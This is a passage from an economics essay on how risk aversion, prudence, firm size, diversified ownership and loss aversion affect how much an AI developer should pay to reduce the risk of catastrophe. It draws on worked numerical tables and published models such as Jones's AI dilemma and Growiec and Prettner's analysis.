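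These prices are for very small reductions in risk. To reduce the risk from 2 to 1 percent, the logarithmic developer would pay 2.07 units, more than twice the 0.9 that a risk-neutral developer would pay. The two weeks of testing, which remove a tenth of a percentage point, are worth about 0.2 units to the logarithmic developer and 0.09 to the risk-neutral one. If the tests cost 0.15 units, only the logarithmic developer would run them.

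The same pattern holds for every concave value function, and the proof is short. Dividing the utility gap by the 90 units at stake gives the average slope of the value function between 10 and 100, which for the logarithm is 0.0256. The price of a percentage point is then 0.90 times the average slope divided by the expected slope, which is the expected marginal utility in the formula. A concave function is steepest at 10 and flattest at 100, so the average slope lies somewhere between u′(10) and u′(100). If catastrophe is almost impossible, the expected slope is close to u′(100), which is below the average, and the developer pays more than 0.90. If catastrophe is almost certain, the expected slope is close to u′(10), which is above the average, and the developer pays less. Between these extremes the expected slope rises in a straight line with *p*, so it crosses the average exactly once. The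 crossover is at

p* = [average slope − u′(100)] ÷ [u′(10) − u′(100)],

which for the logarithm is (0.0256 − 0.01) ÷ (0.1 − 0.01), or about 17 percent.

### Greater aversion can mean less prevention

The same thing happens when both developers are risk-averse but one is more so. The last column of the table is for a developer whose value function is −1/wealth, which is more concave than the logarithm.

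| Baseline risk | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic | More risk averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 9.00 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 2.11 | 4.52 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 1.95 | 3.02 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

*Units paid per percentage point, for small purchases.*

At 2 percent, more risk-averse developers pay more, as most people would expect. At 5 percent, the most risk-averse developer pays slightly less than the logarithmic one. At 10 percent it also pays less than the risk-neutral one, and at 20 percent the order is completely reversed.

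*Self-insurance, self-protection and increased risk aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1985) first showed that greater risk aversion always leads to more self-insurance but need not lead to more self-protection. The result seemed paradoxical because greater risk aversion reliably makes people buy more insurance and take less risk with their investments. But insurance pays out if disaster strikes, whereas money spent on self-protection is gone either way.

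Dionne and Eeckhoudt illustrated the point with a quadratic value function, for which risk aversion raises self-protection only if the probability of loss is below one half. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, explain why one half keeps appearing in this literature. If *p* is the probability of loss, the variance of a gamble with two outcomes (how widely they spread around the average) is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Cutting the probability from 10 percent therefore makes the result more predictable, but the same cut from 90 percent makes it less predictable, because a developer that was almost sure to lose now has a better chance of avoiding the loss.

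### Insurance or gambling

*Paying to Improve Your Chances* (McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1991) gives a more general account. A homeowner who installs a lightning rod and an aspiring model who buys a lavish portfolio of photographs are both paying a fixed sum to make a good outcome more likely. The first purchase seems like insurance and the second like gambling because the house will probably be fine anyway, whereas the model will probably fail anyway.

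They prove that for any two people, one more risk averse than the other, and any pair of outcomes, there is a switching probability of the good outcome. The more risk-averse person spends more when the good outcome is likelier than this, and the spending counts as insurance, but spends less when it is less likely, and the spending counts as a gamble. In the running example, the switching probability is an 83 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for the risk-neutral and logarithmic developers, and about 95 percent for the logarithmic developer and the more risk-averse one in the table.

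So the same two weeks of testing may be insurance when we compare one pair of developers and a gamble when we compare another. This makes the theory hard to test. Peter notes that the threshold depends on both people's attitudes to risk, which a researcher would have to know before making a prediction. However, the choice of comparison hardly matters for a developer that puts its baseline at 2 percent, because 2 percent is on the insurance side for all three value functions in the table. If such a developer has good reason to be risk averse at all, it should pay more than 0.90 units per point.

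A purchase that removes the risk entirely is always insurance. McGuire and colleagues show that if the less risk-averse person is willing to buy complete safety at a given price, the more risk-averse person is too. At a baseline risk of 50 percent, the logarithmic developer would pay only 0.42 units per point for a small reduction, less than half the risk-neutral price. But it would pay 68.4 units to remove all 50 points, compared with 45 for the risk-neutral developer, because it would no longer risk having to pay out of its last 10 units.

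Relying on the marginal condition alone can therefore mislead a developer when the baseline is high. A developer that checks only whether the next step is worthwhile may stop at once, even though a much larger program would leave it better off. McGuire and colleagues find that expected utility can have several such stopping points even when each further dollar buys less safety than the one before. However, spending can seldom remove all the risk. A lightning rod doesn't prevent fires caused by bad wiring, and testing an AI model for one kind of fault leaves others in place.

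### Prudence

The logarithmic developer's crossover is at 17 percent rather than one half because of prudence, which means that the slope of the value function falls quickly at low levels of wealth and more slowly at high ones. The third derivative of a prudent value function is positive. Miles Kimball introduced the term in 1990, because people with such value functions save more when their future income becomes less certain.

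The quadratic function is neither prudent nor imprudent. Its slope falls in a straight line, so the average slope is halfway between the slopes at the two outcomes, and the formula for p* gives one half. The logarithm's slope drops steeply from 0.1 and then levels off toward 0.01. Its average of 0.0256 is far below the halfway value of 0.055, which lowers the crossover. Prudence always puts the crossover with the risk-neutral developer below one half.

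Peter isolates the effect with a numerical example. A person with 200 units has a 65 percent chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to reduce the chance to 35 percent. The average result is 135 either way, and the variance is also the same. Without the purchase, the person will probably end up with 100 but may keep 200. With it, the person will probably have 170 but may be left with 70. Every prudent person turns the offer down, because it moves the uncertainty to where they have the least money. Every imprudent person accepts, and someone with a quadratic value function is indifferent.

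In *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005) generalized this and concluded that prudence and prevention tend to be "opponents rather than allies". If a risk-neutral person would spend enough to bring the probability of loss to exactly one half, any prudent person would spend less. To economists, a prudent company is one that keeps money in reserve, and safety spending uses up the reserve. The result sounds odd because in everyday speech a prudent company is one that takes precautions.

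Most catastrophes that concern an AI developer are much less likely than one half. In that range risk aversion raises the value of prevention and prudence lowers it. Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2013), in *The Value of Risk Reduction*, separate the two by writing the value of a reduction as the risk-neutral price times an adjustment factor, approximately

[1 + (½ − p) × L × A] ÷ [1 + ½ × p(1 − p) × L² × D].

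Here *L* is the loss, and *A* and *D* measure risk aversion and the strength of prudence at the developer's average wealth. When *p* is below one half, the numerator grows with risk aversion and the denominator grows with prudence. Making a value function more concave also changes how its slope varies, so the net effect of greater risk aversion is ambiguous.

The formula is accurate for modest losses. For a 2 percent chance of losing 10 units out of 100, it gives the logarithmic developer's price as 0.105 units per point, which is correct to three decimal places. For a loss of 90 units, it gives 1.27, but the true price is 1.95. The formula is therefore useful for seeing which factors affect the price, but too inaccurate for pricing protection against catastrophe.

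### How the size of the loss matters

For small losses, prudence hardly matters, because the slope of any smooth value function changes almost linearly over a short enough range. Courbage and Rey showed in 2008 that willingness to pay to reduce the risk of a small loss rises with risk aversion whenever the probability of the loss is below one half. But a catastrophe is a large loss, and for large losses that threshold can be much lower.

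| Wealth left after catastrophe | Risk-neutral price | Logarithmic price at a 2% baseline | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 48% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.95 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.55 | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.6% |

As the catastrophe gets worse, the logarithmic developer at first pays more to reduce the risk and then pays less. If the catastrophe would leave it with only a thousandth of its wealth, it pays a third of the risk-neutral price, even at a baseline risk of 2 percent. It cares a great deal about avoiding that outcome, but even more about keeping the little money it would have left if the outcome happened.

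Few companies should act on this result, which follows from the mathematics of the logarithm. Its slope grows without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the last fraction of a unit becomes almost infinitely valuable. A real company in that position would be bankrupt, and its owners would gain little or nothing from the remaining money, so the loss is better treated as terminal.

For losses that the company survives, Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, give a test that does not require solving for the crossover. Risk-averse people spend more than risk-neutral ones if their prudence is below a limit set by the size and probability of the loss. For the logarithm and many similar functions, this holds if the risk that remains at the risk-neutral level of spending is no more than half the share of wealth that would survive the loss. With such a function,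 a developer that would keep 10 percent of its wealth will therefore spend more than a risk-neutral one if that remaining risk is at most 5 percent. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so the logarithmic developer's actual crossover can be higher, at 17 percent.

These results also depend on when the developer pays, because they assume that the money comes from the same wealth that the catastrophe would reduce. Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, finds that prudence increases prevention when people pay for it in one period to reduce a risk in the next. Prevention in this model resembles precautionary saving. If the logarithmic developer has 100 units to use this year, and the catastrophe can only reduce next year's wealth, it will pay 2.30 units per point at any baseline, because the payment no longer makes the worst outcome worse. This holds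 only if the developer would otherwise have used the money this year. If it would have saved the money, paying leaves it with less if the catastrophe comes, so the payment again makes the worst outcome worse.

### When money no longer matters afterward

After a terminal catastrophe, the developer does not miss the money it spent on prevention, so the term p·u′(10) drops out of the expected marginal utility. If *T* is the utility of the terminal outcome, the most the developer will pay per unit of probability becomes

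[u(100) − T] ÷ [(1 − p)·u′(100)].

Gollier and colleagues describe the same formula in the economics of mortality. The utility gap divided by the marginal utility of wealth is known as the fear of ruin, and it roughly equals the value of a statistical life. For a person who does not care about leaving money to heirs, the exact value of a statistical life is the fear of ruin divided by the probability of survival, which is very close to 1 for most people.

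To compare this with the survivable case, suppose the developer regards the terminal catastrophe as exactly as bad as being left with 10 units.

| Baseline risk | Logarithmic, survivable | Risk-neutral, terminal | Logarithmic, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.11 | 0.91 | 2.33 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 1.80 | 4.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 9.00 | 23.03 |

*Units paid per percentage point, for small purchases.*

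The ambiguity disappears because the logarithmic developer pays 2.56 times as much as the risk-neutral one at every baseline. Both prices have 1 − p in the denominator, which cancels in their ratio. A more risk-averse developer would pay an even higher multiple. The fear of ruin is the total value of the 90 lost units divided by the value of the hundredth unit. With a concave function, each of the other lost units is worth more than the hundredth, and the difference grows as the function bends more sharply.

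This conclusion depends on both developers ranking the catastrophe equal to having 10 units. Extinction has no obvious equivalent in money, though bankruptcy may. Crainich and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Eeckhoudt and Hammitt that greater aversion to financial risk can raise the value of a statistical life, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what else is held constant.

Suppose instead that both developers would accept at most a 10 percent chance of the terminal catastrophe in return for doubling their wealth to 200. When the baseline risk is close to zero, the risk-neutral developer would then pay 9.0 units per percentage point of risk reduction, and the logarithmic one only 6.2. Doubling its wealth does less for the logarithmic developer, so if it accepts the same risk for that reward, it must mind the catastrophe less. Concavity does not determine how bad extinction is,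 so it is certain to make small reductions worth more only if the developers already agree on how bad that outcome is compared with some amount of money.

### The dead-anyway effect

The table also shows that when the catastrophe is terminal, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth more if the baseline risk is higher. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) call this the dead-anyway effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. A person who will probably die has little use for money and so may rationally spend almost all of it on a small chance of a cure.

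They apply the idea to a well-known question about Russian roulette. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three. Each change lowers the chance of death by the same amount, one-sixth. But a rational player without heirs should pay more to go from four bullets to three, because the player would still have an even chance of dying, and would then have no use for the money.

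The risk-neutral developer's price also rises, from 0.91 units to 9.00, so the effect does not require a concave value function. Concavity limits how much a developer will spend in total, because paying for safety leaves it poorer and makes each further dollar harder to give up. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment effect. At a baseline of 90 percent, the logarithmic developer pays at a rate of 23.03 units per percentage point for a tiny reduction, but 18.9 units for a full point.

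Pratt and Zeckhauser compared the two effects by holding expected deaths fixed and concentrating the risk on fewer and fewer people. In their example, when a program removed a quarter of the risk, the high-payment effect was stronger, and total willingness to pay fell as the risk became more concentrated. When the program removed a tenth, the dead-anyway effect was stronger and willingness to pay rose. The dead-anyway effect therefore matters most for small reductions, the kind that marginal safety spending buys.

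### What follows if doom is likely

Suppose the head of an AI company believes that there is a 90 percent chance of human extinction. On this reasoning, the company should pay about ten times as much to lower the risk by one percentage point as it would if the chance were 1 percent. The money it keeps will be useful only if humanity survives, and there is only a 10 percent chance of that, while the reduction in risk is worth the same in both cases. Believing that extinction is likely is therefore a reason to spend more on safety rather than give up, as long as a measure still lowers the risk by a full percentage point.

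That condition is often doubtful. Survival may be unlikely because many separate things have to go right, such as the company's own tests, its security and the conduct of its rivals. Improving one of them then raises the chance of survival by a proportion, not by a fixed number of points. A measure that raises the chance by 1 percent of its current level adds 0.99 percentage points when survival is 99 percent likely, but only 0.1 points when it is 10 percent likely. The logarithmic developer would pay about 2.3 units in both cases, because when survival is less likely, the measure adds fewer points but the developer would pay proportionally more for each.

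The inference also fails if the money would have been useful before the catastrophe. In Jones's model of spending against extinction, people enjoy their consumption before the danger arrives, so the condition for the best level of spending does not divide by the probability of survival. A developer that expects extinction in ten years but could put its money to good use until then should not treat the money as nearly worthless.

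If someone still needs money after the disaster, the effect can even reverse. *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) studies people who care about their heirs. When a breadwinner dies, the family loses the future earnings and may need each remaining dollar more than the breadwinner would have. Without life insurance to make up the difference, a higher risk of death makes money more valuable, so willingness to pay for safety falls. Bankruptcy puts a founder who holds nearly all of a personal fortune in the company's shares in a similar position. The company will not need money afterward, but the founder will badly need any that it could have paid out as dividends. Bankruptcy is therefore a survivable catastrophe for the founder, and a high baseline risk makes safety worth less.

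Evidence is mixed on whether people behave as Pratt and Zeckhauser predict. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 survey in which most bids for a reduction in risk were larger when the baseline risk was lower, which is the opposite of the dead-anyway effect. They say that a wish to provide for heirs could explain this. Such surveys concern risks to individuals whose families would live on, so they provide little evidence of how people value a lower risk of extinction.

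Pratt and Zeckhauser themselves reject the dead-anyway effect as a guide to public spending on risks that fall on a few people. Money may be almost worthless to a dying patient, but a public health program spends the money of taxpayers who are mostly healthy. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that if everyone has the same wealth, a government should seek the same reduction in risk per dollar for everyone, whatever their baseline risk. This objection doesn't apply to spending to prevent human extinction, because the people who pay face the same danger as the people they protect.

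But those who pay may disagree about how large the danger is. If the company's head believes the baseline risk is 90 percent when it is really 10 percent, the company will pay nine times what it should for each percentage point of reduction. The error matters far less when both the believed and true risks are small. Raising the baseline from 1 to 2 percent increases the value of a one-point reduction by only about 1 percent, so a developer that thinks catastrophe unlikely can ignore the dead-anyway effect.

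## Should a company be risk averse at all, and how does its size matter?

The logarithmic developer in the running example behaves like a person whose whole fortune is in one company. But most large companies belong to thousands of people who each have only a small part of their savings in the company, and according to textbook finance, such a company should be risk neutral. It would pay 0.90 units to remove each percentage point of risk, whatever the baseline risk. This reasoning is sound for many business risks, but it fails for some of the catastrophes an AI developer might cause.

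### Spreading a risk among many owners

Suppose a company faces an even chance of gaining or losing $1 billion, and each of its shareholders has $1 million and a logarithmic value function. With 10,000 equal shareholders, each stands to gain or lose $100,000 and would pay about $5,000 to avoid the gamble, or $50 million in total. With a million shareholders, each stands to gain or lose $1,000 and would pay only 50 cents, or $500,000 in total. The total falls because the amount each shareholder would pay to avoid a small risk is roughly proportional to the square of its size.

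In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that the total cost of bearing a risk approaches zero as more people share it. They were writing about governments, which they thought should judge public projects by expected value alone. In *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, Gardner (1979) quotes their explanation that the result comes from dividing each risk among many people, not from pooling many projects. Sharpe and Tani describe the same result for insurance syndicates, which come closer to risk neutrality as they gain members.

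Foldes and Rees point out in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* that the theorem holds only if a project's returns are independent of people's other income and each person's share shrinks as the group grows. Public goods fail the second condition because everyone receives the whole benefit. Extinction also fails it, because every shareholder would die however many there were.

### Scarce money and concentrated owners

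Even a company with risk-neutral owners can have a reason to be risk averse. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), in *Risk Management*, start from the fact that money from outside investors often costs a company more than money it has earned. A company that loses its cash may therefore have to give up good investments. In an article for managers, *A Framework for Risk Management*, they report that share prices fall by about 3 percent when companies issue new shares. They also cite a finding that companies cut investment by roughly 35 cents for each dollar of cash flow they lose.

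Their example is an imaginary drug company, Omega, which can pay for research only out of its own cash. Spending $100 million on research would produce future income worth $160 million today, spending $200 million would produce $290 million, and spending $300 million would produce $360 million. Omega should spend $200 million and keep anything beyond that, because the next $100 million would earn only $70 million. Exchange rates might leave it with $100 million, $200 million or $300 million. Currency trades that guarantee $200 million add $130 million of value if Omega would otherwise have had $100 million, and cost it $100 million if it would otherwise have had $300 million, so it gains on average.

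These trades are a form of insurance. The case for prevention is weaker, because prevention also uses up scarce cash. Suppose Omega has $200 million and a small chance of an accident that would cost it $100 million. The accident would destroy $130 million of value, but every dollar Omega spends on prevention comes out of research and costs it $1.30 of value. These effects cancel, so Omega should pay $1 million for each percentage point cut from the chance of an accident, the same as a risk-neutral company with easy access to finance. If Omega instead has $300 million and might lose $200 million, the accident would destroy $230 million of value and prevention would come out of spare cash, so Omega should pay $2.3 million per point, 15 percent more than the risk-neutral price.

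Scarce finance therefore raises the value of safety for a developer with cash in reserve, but perhaps not for one that needs all its cash for computing power. Scarce finance can even make risk attractive. Babenko and Tserlukevich argue in *Embracing Risk* (2016) that costly finance discourages hedging when a company can abandon projects that turn out badly and expand those that turn out well. Many AI developers have large opportunities to expand.

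Financial distress does other harm, such as driving away staff and customers who doubt that the company will survive. This harm adds to the loss from a catastrophe, so even a risk-neutral company should count it.

Some owners also cannot spread their risk. A founder with a logarithmic value function and a whole fortune in the company would want it to pay up to 2.3 units per percentage point, while a diversified shareholder would want it to pay only up to 0.90. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem Revisited* compares ownership records with share prices and finds that companies with more dispersed owners have higher valuations, invest more in fixed assets and hold less cash. The theory predicts this, although such companies may differ in other ways too.

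Founders may also be unusually willing to take risks, even though having so much of their wealth in one company gives them a reason to be cautious. Charles Jones, whose model of spending to reduce extinction risk appeared earlier, told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that the entrepreneurs who design AI may accept gambles that the average person would refuse.

### Catastrophes that hit every asset

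Diversification protects shareholders only if their other assets hold their value when one company fails. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* restricts the theorem to projects whose benefits are independent of the risk to the economy as a whole. An AI catastrophe that disabled banks or power grids would damage almost every asset at once.

Suppose a shareholder has $100,000 in an index fund, of which $2,000 is in the developer. A catastrophe would destroy 90 percent of the developer's value and 10 percent of everything else. The shareholder would lose $1,800 on the developer and $9,800 on the other companies, so even a risk-neutral shareholder should want the developer to spend more than six times as much on safety as its own losses justify. A board that considers only the developer's share price will ignore most of the shareholder's loss.

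Risk aversion raises the price further, because people need money more after a disaster that has made everyone poorer. If a catastrophe halved everyone's consumption, a person with a logarithmic value function would value each dollar lost then twice as much as one lost before. So having diversified shareholders justifies a company in being risk neutral about a fire in one data center, but not about a collapse of the whole economy.

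### What is the value function concave in?

So far, the value function has assigned value to amounts of money. But a developer may care more about its market position, the capability of its models or its benefit to humanity, and a value function that is concave in one of these may be linear or convex in another.

A company's market position can make a gamble worthwhile. If the leading developer is worth 100 units and the second is worth 20, the second should accept an even chance of taking the lead or losing everything, because the gamble is worth 50 units on average. A safety measure that delays it by two weeks may then seem to sacrifice a lot of value, even to risk-neutral owners.

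If other developers would supply most of the same benefits, a developer whose mission is to benefit humanity should worry less about its own bankruptcy than its shareholders do, and more about harm to other people. The mission alone doesn't make it risk averse. A developer that values every life saved equally is risk neutral about lives. But if it expects to solve the most important problems first and find less valuable uses for its models later, its value function is concave, which makes it risk averse.

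A developer's willingness to gamble also depends on whether its value function has an upper limit. A logarithmic value function has no upper limit, so a developer with 100 units would accept a 99 percent chance of falling to 10 units if the prize for success were large enough. The more risk-averse developer in the previous section has the value function −1/wealth, which always stays below zero. Its value is −0.01 at 100 units and −0.1 at 10 units, so it would refuse any gamble with more than a 10 percent chance of falling to 10 units, even if success brought unlimited wealth.

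*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* applies the same idea to population. It starts from a model by Jones in which individual benefits have a ceiling but each additional person counts equally. The paper finds that if AI raised population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, society should accept up to a 52 percent risk of extinction in exchange. The limit falls to 36 percent if value rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8 percent with a more concave function. A developer that says its purpose is to benefit humanity could defend any of these limits, depending on how it counts future people.

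### The effect of size

A concave value function is nearly straight over changes that are small relative to a company's wealth, so a large company should treat a given loss almost as a risk-neutral company would. The table shows how much a developer with a logarithmic value function would pay for small reductions in risk when the baseline risk is close to zero.

| Wealth before | Wealth after catastrophe | Loss | Price per percentage point | Price compared with risk-neutral |
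|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 2.30 | 2.6 times |
| 1,000 | 910 | 90 | 0.94 | 1.05 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 23.0 | 2.6 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 46.1 | 4.7 times |

A developer with 100 units treats a loss of 90 as if it were about 2.6 times as large. With 1,000 units, it treats the same loss as only about 1.05 times as large. A company that has grown tenfold might conclude that it can now ignore risk aversion.

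But this is true only if the loss stays at 90 units. A catastrophe that took nine-tenths of the smaller company's wealth might also take nine-tenths of the larger one's, for example because customers left or a government banned its products. The multiple would then still be 2.6, because with logarithmic utility it depends only on the share of wealth the company would lose. The price per percentage point would be ten times the smaller company's.

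An AI developer's losses are likely to grow with the company, because it grows by selling more capable models to more people, so an accident can do more harm. If the catastrophe would leave the company with 10 units regardless of its previous size, growth makes risk aversion matter even more, as the last row shows.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

A society deciding whether to develop advanced AI faces a similar question about scale. Growth would make it richer, but each further gain might be worth less, while extinction would end everything it already had. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asks how large a risk of extinction society should accept for that growth.

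In Jones's simple model, running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent and adds a 1 percent risk of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. The AI is worth running until growth raises that value to ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss from a 1 percent risk of extinction then equals the 10 percent gain in consumption.

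With a logarithmic value function, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 percent. With the −1/wealth function, it should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. With a still more concave function, −1/wealth², it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, then under all three functions society should never start. Jones says he made up these yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

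In a second model, society either adopts AI permanently, facing a single risk of extinction at the start instead of a yearly one, or continues to grow at 2 percent a year without it. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10 percent, and if it also halves mortality, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The last two columns give the value of small reductions in the risk, in years of present consumption per percentage point. Jones does not calculate these values, but they follow from his equations.

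| Value function | Acceptable risk, growth only | Acceptable risk, mortality also halved | Value of one point, growth only | Value of one point, mortality also halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| −1/wealth | 4.9% | 29% | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| More concave | 1.9% | 26.5% | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The two most concave of the three utility functions have a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent. If AI brings only growth, then, the acceptable risk depends mainly on whether utility has a ceiling. Longer lives have a much larger effect, because people who already live well gain more from another year of life than from another purchase. If AI doubles the length of life, the acceptable risk is at least 25 percent under all three functions.

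### Why other economists find lower limits

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower limits for an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy and raises growth to 30 percent a year. Their baseline assumes a value function that curves more than the logarithm but less than −1/wealth, and a society that discounts the future by 3 percent a year. Under these assumptions, society should accept the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction would come after 50 years, because the AI's goals had drifted and nobody could correct them, the limit is about 1.2 percent, on top of a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction. This limit is higher because discounting makes everything after the fiftieth year worth only 22 percent of what it would be worth if it began today.

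These limits depend heavily on how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. They assume that life has no value at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Since people consume roughly $47,000 a year, the minimum is about one dollar a year. On this scale, life today already has 99.5 percent of the greatest value that growth could ever give it. A year of life is also worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value and leaving everything else unchanged raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

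The low limits therefore show how strongly the answer depends on the value of life, but they are weak evidence that society should refuse a 1 percent risk. Growiec and Prettner argue more convincingly that the people who decide may not share the public's attitude to risk. They note that the heads of AI companies and political leaders seem unusually tolerant of existential risk, and may also feel that competition forces them to take it.

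### From the decision to develop to the next purchase

Both models concern whether to develop AI at all. A developer that has already decided to go ahead must instead decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and the two questions can have opposite answers. In the table of Jones's results, the society with the almost logarithmic utility function accepts the most risk, but it would also pay the most to reduce it. It would give up 5.4 percent of a year's consumption to cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, while the society whose utility function is −1/wealth would give up only 3.4 percent.

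This is because Jones gives each society the same value for a year of life today, but the society with almost logarithmic utility expects to gain much more from growth, so it has more to lose. It accepts a large risk if that is the only way to get AI, but once it has decided to develop AI, each percentage point of safety protects a more valuable outcome. A developer that justifies a risky project by its enormous expected benefits should therefore be especially willing to pay for safety.

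The limits affect the value of a safety investment if society can still refuse the technology. Suppose the limit is 1.9 percent and the risk is 5 percent. Tests that lower the risk to 4.9 percent are worth nothing to a society that will refuse the AI anyway, while a larger program that brings the risk below 1.9 percent could make the AI worth having. If companies will release the AI regardless, the reduction to 4.9 percent is valuable too.

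Growiec and Prettner also estimate what society would pay for safety if it could not stop development. With a logarithmic value function, it would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Such a large sacrifice is plausible because their example assumes growth of 30 percent a year, at which consumption rises eightfold in about seven years. Giving up that share would amount to having the same growth seven years later. Because the estimate is for removing a large risk from a very rich future, it is a poor guide to what a company should pay today for two weeks of testing.

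Jones leaves safety spending out of *The A.I. Dilemma*, but *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for the effective altruism community, adds a six-month pause to his simple model. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, but delays growth of 30 percent a year. The pause makes society slightly worse off in most cases the post considers. It helps only if the value function is weakly curved and either society discounts the future very little or the pause achieves the larger reduction. A society with a strongly curved function runs the AI for only a short time, so it benefits from the lower yearly risk for fewer years. The gains from a pause can reach 3.3 percent of the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4 percent.

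### Does a more capable developer buy more safety?

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes the related claim that capability research can increase the safety budget of a developer that wants to be safe but is under pressure to move quickly. If each further gain in capability matters less to the developer than the one before, it will give up more for safety as it becomes more capable.

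The table on company size shows when this is true, if its units measure capability instead of money. If a catastrophe would leave the developer with 10 units however capable it had become, the logarithmic developer would give up 2.3 units to lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point when it has 100 units, and 46 units when it has 1,000. The share of its capability it would give up doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 percent. The same holds for extinction if the developer thinks it is as bad as having 10 units.

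But if the catastrophe destroys a fixed 90 units, the amount worth giving up for safety falls from 2.30 to 0.94 as the developer grows. A larger developer can more easily give up resources for safety, but it can also more easily bear the loss, and the second effect is stronger. Diminishing returns to capability are therefore not enough to support the claim unless the loss grows with the developer or destroys it.

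The returns may not diminish either, because a developer close to overtaking the leader may value the next advance more than the last, as in the market position example. Redwood Research adds that the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to other companies through products, new staff, conversations and hacking. If rivals soon have the same capability, the developer has no more room to slow down than before.

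A larger safety budget may not reduce risk. If becoming more capable raises a developer's baseline risk from 2 to 4 percent, the extra spending has to cut risk by more than two percentage points to make anyone safer. Redwood Research also limits its argument to developers that share the values and beliefs of the people who want them to be safe. A developer that cares mainly about profit may use its greater capability to earn more, and spend only as much on safety as its own potential losses justify.

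## How does loss aversion change the value of safety spending?

A loss-averse developer may spend more or less on safety than a risk-neutral one. It weighs the large loss from a catastrophe against the certain loss of the money spent on safety, and its reference point determines which weighs more. In the running example, a risk-neutral developer pays 0.90 units to lower the risk from 2 to 1 percent, while a loss-averse one may pay as little as 0.40 or as much as 1.98.

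### Prospect theory's value function

Prospect theory assigns a value to each change *x* from the reference point. The version that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their students' choices in 1992 is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, so each further unit matters less the farther it lies from the reference point. The curve is therefore concave for gains and convex for losses, so people tend to avoid risk when every outcome is a gain and seek it when every outcome is a loss. Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*, lists this reversal, called the reflection effect, among the departures from expected utility that Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979. The full theory also applies a separate weighting to probabilities.

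The theory does not specify the reference point. Collins points out that it might be the status quo, past consumption, a goal or an expectation. To isolate the effect of loss aversion, the first calculations below use a value function that is straight except for a kink at the reference point.

The factor of 2.25 is uncertain. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* compares the recent average of 1.955 with an earlier meta-analysis of 33 studies of brand choice, which gave 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model. Collins's *The case against loss aversion* presents Gal and Rucker's argument that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. If they are right, the factor is 1 and a developer with a linear value function should follow the risk-neutral rule.

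### Measuring from no spending and no accident

Suppose the developer's reference point is its present 100 units, with no spending and no accident. Without the purchase, it has a 2 percent chance of losing 90 units, which it values at −2.25 × 0.02 × 90 = −4.05. If it pays *d* to halve the risk, it loses *d* for certain and has a 1 percent chance of losing another 90, which it values at −2.25 × (*d* + 0.9). The two values are equal when *d* is 0.90, so the most it would pay is the same as the risk-neutral price.

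The loss-aversion factor cancels because it multiplies both the cost and the benefit. *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance* cites the decision theorist Peter Wakker for the rule that loss aversion affects only choices that mix gains with losses. If a developer measures outcomes against a year without spending or accidents, both count as losses, so its degree of loss aversion doesn't affect its choice.

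### Treating the cost as a loss and safety as a gain

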